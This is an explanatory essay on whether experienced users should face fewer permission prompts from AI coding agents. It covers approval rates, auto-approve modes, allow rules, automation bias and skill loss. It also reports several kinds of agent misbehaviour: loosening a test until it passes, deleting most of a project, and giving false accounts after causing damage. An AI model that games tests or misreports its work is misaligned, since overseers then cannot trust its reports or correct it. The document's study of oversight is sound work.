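# Loosening oversight of AI systems for experienced users

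## Permission prompts and the ways they are loosened

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, using tools that read files, run commands or fetch material from the internet. Some steps can do damage, so most agents stop at certain points and ask the user to approve what comes next. Driver-assistance systems similarly check that the driver is still watching the road. Both are forms of oversight, which means watching an AI system's work and being able to stop, correct or refuse it. The supervisor is the person who does the watching, usually the system's user.

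Permission prompts wear on people, and by default a user in their third year with a system faces the same prompts as one in their first week. Many people think experienced users should have lighter oversight, and many users have already turned the prompts off. Whether they are right depends largely on whether people keep paying attention to repeated prompts, and whether practice improves their judgement or only makes them trust the system more. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software for developers.

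### One task and its prompts

A permission prompt is a request for the user's approval before an AI agent takes an action. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro used to handle a request to fix a failing test. Kiro asked for approval before running the test suite, again before editing the source file, and again before rerunning the tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works similarly in its Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, but not before reading files inside the project.

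The prompt for running the tests shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. In Anthropic's example, the developer can choose from four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this kind; yes, and switch to a mode with fewer prompts; or no. Two of the three yes answers also reduce the number of prompts the developer will see later.

Now suppose the test still fails. The agent asks to download a missing package, and the developer agrees. Then it asks to run `node scripts/reset-db.js`, a script that clears old records out of the test database. Because of a configuration mistake, the script points at the live customer database, but the command doesn't show this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies the same weakness in real prompts, which show commands but not their effects on files. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for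 example, authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without being asked, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to support a decision.

Prompts exist for cases like the database request, and two quantities describe how well they work. The danger rate is the share of proposed actions that would do serious harm if approved. The catch rate is the share of those dangerous actions that the supervisor stops. If the developer answers 10,000 prompts in a year and 10 are like the database request, the danger rate is 0.1%. If the developer refuses 4 of those 10, the catch rate is 40% and the other 6 go through.

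Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. After two hundred uneventful test runs, the developer has good reason to approve `npm test` at a glance, but those runs are very weak evidence about a script that deletes records. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. A developer shows this bias by noticing the word "reset", having a moment of doubt, and approving anyway on the assumption that the agent must have checked.

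### What approval rates can and cannot show

Users approve almost all permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%, up from the 93% given in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in March 2026. Giri and Raina found that, in one week of interactive command-line sessions, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls (individual uses of a tool by the agent). Users approved 97.1% of these requests, which means they refused fewer than five per thousand tool calls.

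It is tempting to read these numbers as proof that nobody is looking. They don't prove that, because most requests are safe and a careful supervisor would approve them too. Write $d$ for the danger rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $r$ for the share of safe actions that the user refuses for other reasons. The approval rate is then

$$1 - dc - (1-d)r$$

Suppose the developer with 10,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, refuses 3% of the safe requests because the agent has misread the task. If they also catch all 10 dangerous actions, they approve 96.9% of prompts. If they catch none, they approve 97.0%. No one could detect that difference of a tenth of a percentage point in usage data. A 97% approval rate would not by itself show that the developer had approved any dangerous actions unless more than 3% of requests were dangerous.

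The assumption that many refusals have nothing to do with danger is realistic. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but still takes the approval rate as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. Its better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users are evidently willing to say no when they have something substantial to read. But there are many more reasons to reject a plan than a request to run tests, so some of the gap would exist even if everyone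 read every prompt carefully.

Developers' own reports are more direct. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. That trust may be well calibrated for some types of action, but it is harder to defend for reading passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved in this way. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

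So there is good reason to think that users pay little attention to many prompts. Measuring how many dangerous actions they approve as a result requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

### Four ways of loosening oversight

Oversight of a coding agent can loosen when the user picks a less restrictive mode or saves rules that exempt certain actions, when the maker changes the default for everyone, or when the system allows more actions for people who have used it long enough. Only the last ties oversight to experience as a matter of policy.

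**Freer modes.** A mode sets which actions run without a prompt. Claude Code has six:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | File reads inside the project and a few other harmless actions |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands |
| Plan | Reads, plus commands that an automated reviewer approves, where one is available |
| Auto | Everything, subject to an automated reviewer |
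| Don't ask | File reads inside the project and tools approved in advance; the program refuses most other requests |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no reviewer |

An automated reviewer is a second AI model that allows or blocks each action in place of the user. Auto-approve is the general name for any setting that lets an agent act without asking the user. The code editor Cursor offers similar choices in its Allowlist, Auto-review and Run Everything modes. Cursor's *run modes* recommends Run Everything to people who "accept the risk and want zero prompts". According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its agent Codex reduces prompts by using a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system. The sandbox typically confines the agent to the current project, with network access off by default, and Codex asks mainly when an action would cross the boundary. In *How Agents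 Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and concluded that they often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they have little control over.

Many users choose neither. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with the equivalent setting, `trust-all-tools`. Anthropic recommends the bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a bad command can't reach anything valuable. It does not report how many of the 25% were running in one, so the figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions that started fully exposed. The approval rates above, including the 97%, cover only people who are still being asked, so they to some extent exclude the users who find prompts most irritating.

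Users do not always choose a mode deliberately. Claude Code puts the switch to auto mode inside the permission prompt. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the editor kept reverting to Auto-review. Someone replied that a checkbox on the approval card, ticked by default, enables this mode.

An **allow rule** is a saved instruction that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. A Claude Code user who picks "don't ask again" for a shell command creates one that applies to every later session in the same code repository, but the equivalent approval for file edits expires when the session ends. Users can also write rules by hand, including deny rules, which take precedence over allow rules.

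The broader a rule is, the more oversight it removes. A rule for `npm test *` covers only test runs, while a rule for `node *` covers anything, because Node is an interpreter and runs whatever script it is given. If the developer with the failing test had saved the `node *` rule earlier, the database script would have run without a prompt, however vigilant the developer was that day.

Rules of this breadth are common. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had interpreter rules that Anthropic calls "essentially equivalent in practice". These seem to be shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who had written a rule had exempted nearly every command. A wider measure, which counts anyone who had either bypassed permissions or clicked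 "don't ask again" for a shell command, comes to 62%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". Codex sometimes proposes a rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it.

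The maker can also loosen prompts for everyone at once by changing the default. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode instead of asking for permission by default. Later versions extend this to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions generally. People who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some got a one-time invitation to switch. The change was the same for new and experienced users on the same plan. Amazon was more cautious with Kiro's automated reviewer, launched in November, which is off until the user turns it on.

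**Latitude by tenure.** Tenure is how long or how often a person has used a system, counted in sessions, months or miles. As of December 2026, no commercial coding agent appears to loosen its prompts on that basis. Claude Code's starting mode is set by a command-line flag if there is one, otherwise by the user's settings, and otherwise by a built-in default that varies with the plan and platform. The first session after installation may start in Manual mode because the program may not yet have fetched its configuration from Anthropic's servers, and the same thing can happen to a long-standing user after an upgrade. Users or administrators choose the settings that control prompts in Codex, Cursor and Kiro. Tenure does have an indirect effect, because experienced users turn on auto-approve more often. The clearest proposal for a formal tenure rule is to relax Tesla's attention warnings after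 10,000 miles.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype of a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in based on the developer's past decisions. A statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity and the number of earlier approvals and denials. Depending on the score, the action runs silently, runs with a line in a summary, or waits for the developer. Five approvals on a minor file make the agent less likely to check in about that part of the project in future sessions, while three denials elsewhere make it more likely to check in there. The developer can revoke any freedom the agent has gained.

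Hedwig's latitude depends on how much trust a developer has shown in the agent on a particular kind of work. That trust is not evidence that the developer supervises well, because five approvals count the same whether the developer studied each request or read none of them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and they advise designers not to treat it as a stable preference.

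### A scale of autonomy

A common vocabulary for how far oversight has loosened comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. Their five levels take their names from the role left to the user:

- As an **operator**, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. The developer finds the bug and the agent suggests a line of code.
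- As a **collaborator**, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any part of it.
- As a **consultant**, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. It might ask which of two fixes the developer prefers.
- As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on something consequential, such as the database script.
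- As an **observer**, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Real tools fit the scale only loosely. In Manual mode, Claude Code plans and leads the work, as at the consultant level, but needs permission for steps as small as a test run, which is closer to the operator level. Bypass mode resembles the observer level, except that the developer can still interrupt and redirect the agent. Wu and colleagues first tried the five roles in their questionnaire, but pilot participants found them hard and slow to interpret, so the final version asked for a rating from close supervision to independent work. On that simpler scale, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing or planning, accounted for only 2.1%.

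In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. They see a particular hazard at the approver level, where a disengaged user may lapse into "meaningless rubber stamping". For risky deployments, they propose a certificate from an outside body that caps the level at which an agent may run. The cap would depend on the agent's technical specification and the environment it works in, not on the experience of the person supervising it.

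## The case for letting experienced users approve less

A developer who turns off most permission prompts may still be supervising. After hundreds of sessions with a coding agent, a person can let it work, follow its output and stop it when something goes wrong. Supporters of lighter oversight think this is safer than pressing "yes" thousands of times a year. They argue that prompts waste limited attention, that experienced users know where an agent tends to fail, and that someone watching a whole run can see problems that aren't visible in any single prompt.

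Suppose the agent with the failing test tries two fixes that don't work, then loosens the test until it passes. Each approval prompt shows a small, reasonable-looking edit, but a developer following the run can see that the bug is still there. Wrong turns like this are usually easier to spot over ten steps than in one, and they were the most common reason for stepping in among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed.

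Fewer prompts could even mean a higher catch rate. Let $q$ be the share of dangerous actions that still bring up a prompt, $c_1$ the share of those that the user refuses, and $c_2$ the share of the remaining dangerous actions that the user stops by watching. The overall catch rate is

$$q\,c_1 + (1-q)\,c_2$$

In an invented example, a developer answers 10,000 prompts a year, 10 of them for dangerous actions, and refuses 4 of those 10. The developer then exempts routine commands and keeps 500 prompts, for things like deletions and deployments. The same total review time now allows more than two minutes per prompt instead of seven seconds. With the extra time, the developer refuses 80% of the dangerous actions that still prompt, and stops 10% of the others by watching. If 7 of the 10 dangerous actions are among the 500 prompts, the catch rate rises from 40% to 59%. If only 3 are, it falls to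 31%. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the user knows which kinds of action are dangerous. Full auto-approve leaves no prompts, so watching alone would have to catch more than 40% of dangerous actions to be an improvement.

### The cost of attention

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, provides the best figures on the limits of human attention. By August 2026, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

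*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the weekly reading time by department as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, an engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output, and code takes longer to understand than prose.

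Nobody needs to read all of it, and these figures make a policy of reviewing everything very hard to defend, because supervisors have to choose what to look at. Prompts are often a poor guide to what needs attention. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a cut finger.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents in the study spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. That includes time when an agent had finished and needed a new instruction, so the figure doesn't measure the delay from permission prompts alone. Hochstein adds that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

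Employees have responded by supervising at a higher level. They build tools that show what their agents are doing, set one agent to review another's output, and have agents sort the requests that other agents send. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that this "meta-work" grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions.

Some evidence suggests that code quality has held up. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that Anthropic compared code written by agents with code the same employees wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Employees deleted or reverted the two at similar rates. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs, but it is almost no evidence about rare disasters, since a wiped customer database would not show up as a reverted change.

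The scarcity of attention is also a problem for the argument based on it. If engineers can't read a tenth of what their agents produce, they can't watch most runs from start to finish either. A developer with one agent can plausibly replace approval with watching, but one with eight agents on auto-approve is probably spot-checking them and may see a mistake only after the agent has finished.

### What experienced users know

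Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Even with a lot of practice, they were selective about what they delegated. They tended to hand over work that was easy to check, self-contained or low-stakes, and to keep design decisions for themselves. Although most used Claude constantly, more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

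One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented junior engineer might suggest. Only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. This is a very good example for the argument, but the experience needed was in security, which years of using Claude would not necessarily have provided.

Another engineer compared learning to trust Claude with learning to trust Google Maps, first on unfamiliar routes, then on partly familiar ones, and finally on the daily commute. By then, the engineer followed the app's detours, assuming it had considered all the options. That trust may be justified, but trusting the app is different from knowing where it goes wrong.

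Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a larger sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests or committed code.

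| | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |
| Agent actions per prompt from the user | about 5 | about 12 (expert) |

The comparison of success rates holds constant the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the user's broad occupational group. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject seems to be enough. Users with more expertise also set off longer chains of work with each instruction and got better results, as supporters of lighter oversight would expect.

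This evidence has two limitations. The expertise rating and the outcome come from the same transcript, and a user who catches Claude's mistakes will both look like an expert and be more likely to finish the task. Some of the relationship may therefore come from how Anthropic defined expertise. A successful session can also be unsafe, since it can pass every test even after the agent has copied a password into a public file.

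The bigger problem with a tenure rule is that expertise depends on the task. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce counts as an expert at that job. A system that relaxed its prompts after 500 sessions could ask the engineer for few approvals on their first Rust project while asking the accountant, in their first week, to approve every step.

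The evidence on tenure itself is thinner. In the March edition of its *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for its Claude chatbot at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often, or about 3 points when the comparison was within the same narrow task. They were also less likely to hand work over with a bare instruction and more likely to go back and forth with Claude, although Anthropic had earlier suggested that experienced users might automate more. This doesn't contradict the pattern in Claude Code, because chat users mostly judge answers and don't approve actions, but it does suggest that practice doesn't always lead people to supervise less. People who gave up on Claude within six months are missing from the experienced group, which probably makes long use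 look somewhat more valuable than it is.

### From approving to interrupting

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) provides the main evidence that experienced users keep supervising after they stop approving actions. It draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see when users stepped in. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, the service through which other companies build on Claude, but could only examine each of those calls separately. Claude did much of the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data.

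Anthropic measured the experience of Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by counting their sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. That share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic counts a turn as the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and users can interrupt at any point.

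Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting. Experienced users' higher interruption rate may also reflect better instincts about when to intervene. If they had simply stopped caring, they would probably interrupt less. Anthropic concludes that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight".

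The API data loosely fit this account. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The second explanation is a guess, because Anthropic can't measure user tenure on the API.

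Turning prompts off also leaves one check in place, because the agent can still stop by itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and requesting approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

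### Why else interruptions might rise

Users in Manual mode can reject an action when prompted, but users on auto-approve can only stop one by interrupting. Interruptions should therefore rise as more sessions run without prompts, even if users don't become more watchful.

How much of the rise could this explain? Suppose users interrupt a fixed share of turns under auto-approve and a smaller fixed share otherwise, whatever their experience. Treat the 20% and 40% of sessions as shares of turns. For the overall rate to go from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns under auto-approve and only 1% of the rest. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so something else was probably going on. (Allow rules muddy this, since many users who never turn on full auto-approve have exempted most commands anyway.)

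Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on more complex tasks, a possibility Anthropic raises. People interrupt more on such tasks. Longer turns would have a similar effect because they leave more time to interrupt.

The experienced users may also have differed from less experienced users from the start. Someone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day, including weekends. Such heavy users are probably mostly professional developers, while the people with 10 sessions include many who were trying the tool out. The study also covers at most five months of experience, so it can't show what happens to attention in a third year.

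The default setting may also explain part of the rise in auto-approve. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find a setting they would have chosen on the first day. The comparison would be hard to repeat now that the default has changed.

It isn't clear that experienced users step in more often overall. Suppose a user who approves actions manually gets five prompts per turn and refuses each one 3% of the time. They would refuse at least once in about 14% of turns. If the study's interruption rate leaves out refusals, a user who went from that pattern to interrupting 9% of turns would be stepping in less often than before.

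### What interruptions catch

The study doesn't measure whether interruptions stop dangerous actions, so $c_2$ in the formula above remains unknown.

Anthropic looked at why people interrupt Claude in a sample of 500,000 cases. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. Most of these interruptions look like steering, and none of the common reasons was that the agent was about to do something destructive, although some of the corrections may have prevented real harm.

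Interrupting can also come too late. The script that clears the customer database may finish in a second or two, and a developer watching the screen would learn about it afterwards. Interrupting works well against mistakes that build up over minutes, such as the agent repeatedly loosening the test, but for a fast action that can't be undone, an approval prompt has the advantage of appearing before the action runs.

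Such actions appear to be rare. In the API sample, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. For the other 99.2%, stepping in late may often be good enough. If the same share held for the developer with 10,000 prompts, keeping prompts only for irreversible actions would leave about 80 a year, few enough to read properly. This is probably the most attractive version of the case for approving less, but it needs a reliable way to tell which actions are irreversible, and the database script looks like any other script. It also supports only selective prompts, whereas the setting that spread among experienced users in the study was full auto-approve.

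### Whether models can handle more autonomy

Anthropic also claims a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, a user who requires fewer approvals is giving the agent autonomy it can already handle.

Some of the evidence comes from within Anthropic. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's study of its engineers found a similar trend over an earlier six months, when the number of actions the agent took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20.

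The rest of the evidence is that the longest turns in Claude Code got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements were contributing. For comparison, the evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model runs.

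The overhang is plausible as a claim about getting work done but much weaker as a claim about safety, because an agent could succeed twice as often and still delete the wrong database as often as before. A long turn also shows only that the user let the agent keep going, which may have been unwise.

The internal figures are also weak evidence that experience in particular justifies less oversight. Anthropic's models improved over those months while its employees were gaining practice, and the averages can't separate the two effects. If better models explain most of the drop in interventions, a newcomer using the same model could reduce oversight almost as much, and the argument favours fewer approval prompts for everyone. Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 followed that reasoning.

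Anthropic advises policymakers not to require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It suggests asking instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, which is a narrower recommendation than loosening oversight for anyone with enough experience. The evidence against requiring approval of every action is fairly good, at least for software. Effective monitoring is harder when one person is running many agents, and harder still outside software, where a supervisor may not be able to run a test to see whether the work is right. In law or medicine, checking an agent's output can take as much expertise as producing it, and Anthropic expects that the shift away from approving each step may be slower there or take a different form.

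## The case for keeping human checks whatever the user's experience

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the attention, judgement and knowledge of the work that people need to oversee it. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". If so, the longest-serving users may be the least ready to step in, whereas a rule that relaxes oversight with tenure assumes they supervise agents at least as well as new users do.

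This position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiments of its own. It doesn't discuss tenure rules directly, so any implications for them are inferred.

### From less practice to worse interventions

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about operators of industrial plants. Automation changes the operator's job from running the process to watching it and taking over when something goes wrong. It removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the operator with the hard parts and fewer chances to practise.

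Operators who stop controlling a plant by hand gradually lose the skill. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target in both directions. Bainbridge warns that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often.

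Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing, which researchers now call a loss of situation awareness. People running a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for that and must act on very little information.

Both losses make the intervention worse. Operators usually take over when the plant is already behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual but have less. They may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last action.

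The same thing could happen to a developer who has let an agent look after the test database for a year. When the agent asks to run `node scripts/reset-db.js`, the developer needs to remember that a configuration file determines which database the script clears. Someone who had edited that file by hand the week before would be more likely to check it.

A permission prompt at least gives the developer time to read the script before answering. A developer who relies on interrupting the agent is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, so her argument is strongest against the way experienced users tend to supervise.

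Mitchell and colleagues add some problems specific to agents. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. A developer who relies on passing tests could miss that an agent had loosened a test until it passed. They also describe a possible feedback loop: if companies train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the models may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. This is plausible, but they present no evidence that it has happened with coding agents.

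### How much skill people lose

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a study that followed professional developers over time, in which 82% spent less time writing code and the work shifted towards checking it. Developers are therefore getting less practice at writing code, but checking is also practice, and it is closer to what a supervisor does. Reviewing an agent's code all day might preserve a developer's judgement better than watching dials preserved a plant operator's.

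The best measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether clinicians get worse at working without AI after using it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced software that helps detect polyps. The endoscopists found adenomas (potentially precancerous growths) in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without the software in the three months after.

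The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The study wasn't randomised, and a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. Still, such experienced doctors may have lost a fifth of their detection rate within months.

The evidence from software is more about people failing to learn. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who did the same tasks without it. Developers who delegated all the coding did worst. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, counts at least three empirical studies that found skill atrophy, two of them from AI vendors, which have a commercial interest in the opposite result.

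Bainbridge worried that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Software may face the same problem. A rule based on the number of sessions would treat an engineer with twenty years of programming and two years of using agents the same as a graduate who has only ever programmed with agents, even though the graduate may never have acquired the engineer's knowledge.

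This evidence suggests that a long history of using an agent doesn't guarantee the skills needed to supervise it. It doesn't show that the people who have used an agent longest are the worst supervisors. An expert who has lost a fifth of their skill may still be much better than a beginner, and in Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people with more expertise at a task got better results.

### The proposed remedies

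**Deliberate friction** makes people think before they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having users write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or asking them "what assumption does this approval rest on?" when the stakes are high. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported experimental evidence that forcing people to engage in this way can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike such systems. This is a serious drawback when a coding agent's user can turn the friction off.

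**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures after temporarily doing its job by hand. The result is encouraging, but a laboratory monitoring task is very different from reviewing an agent's code.

**Practice without the tool** is the most direct answer to skill loss. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. She cautioned that operators can't rehearse an unknown fault in a simulator, so training should teach general strategies. A developer might fix one bug a week by hand, or occasionally restore a database from its backup. Neither Bainbridge nor Mitchell and colleagues report a test of whether such practice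 keeps someone good at supervising, though it would be easy to try.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement and letting users review finished work as a batch. Both changes would reduce the number of prompts, so their argument is compatible with loosening oversight of routine actions for everyone. It is much harder to reconcile with dropping a check on a dangerous action because the user has used the system for a long time.

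Bainbridge thought operators who dealt with frequent alarms would keep their skills because they had to think about the process and control it. Pressing "yes" to prompts ten thousand times a year requires neither, so keeping every prompt would do little to stop skills fading. Mitchell and colleagues' case for human checks depends on giving supervisors something real to do.

### What happens when nobody checks

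*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of damage by AI agents, including 80 that involved auto-approved actions. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user couldn't fully recover the data or secrets involved. Users also couldn't rely on the agent to tell them something had gone wrong. In the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and gave a false account of events 11% of the time.

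These reports can't show how often agents cause damage or how much auto-approve adds to the risk. The paper includes them because they described misuse, and they come from places such as GitHub, social media and product forums. No one knows how many sessions went well over the same period. Of the 290 reports, 83 described a weakness but no demonstrated harm.

It is easy to see why the missing denominator matters. Let $p$ be the share of harmful sessions that used auto-approve, and $a$ the share of all sessions that used it. The risk of a session on auto-approve, relative to other sessions, is

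$$\frac{p/a}{(1-p)/(1-a)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 80 out of 290, or 27.6%. If 25% of all sessions used auto-approve, as in Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, the relative risk is about 1.1, almost no difference. If 13.4% did, as in Amazon's figures for Kiro, the relative risk is about 2.5. Neither number is a real estimate, because the figures come from different tools and periods, and people don't report every accident. The paper also didn't classify users by experience, so the reports can't show whether experienced users on auto-approve fare better than beginners.

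User review was a factor in 105 of the reports, but the model's mistakes contributed to 168, and weaknesses in the harness, the program that carries out the model's commands, contributed to 218. Some reports had more than one of these causes. The paper also says that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything.

Its own solution is a file system called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them. It also asks the user for permission when the agent tries to reach sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. This keeps a human check but moves most of it to the end of the task. YoloFS would not have saved the customer database if that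 database was on another machine, because it has no control there.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the companies that make these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

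The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

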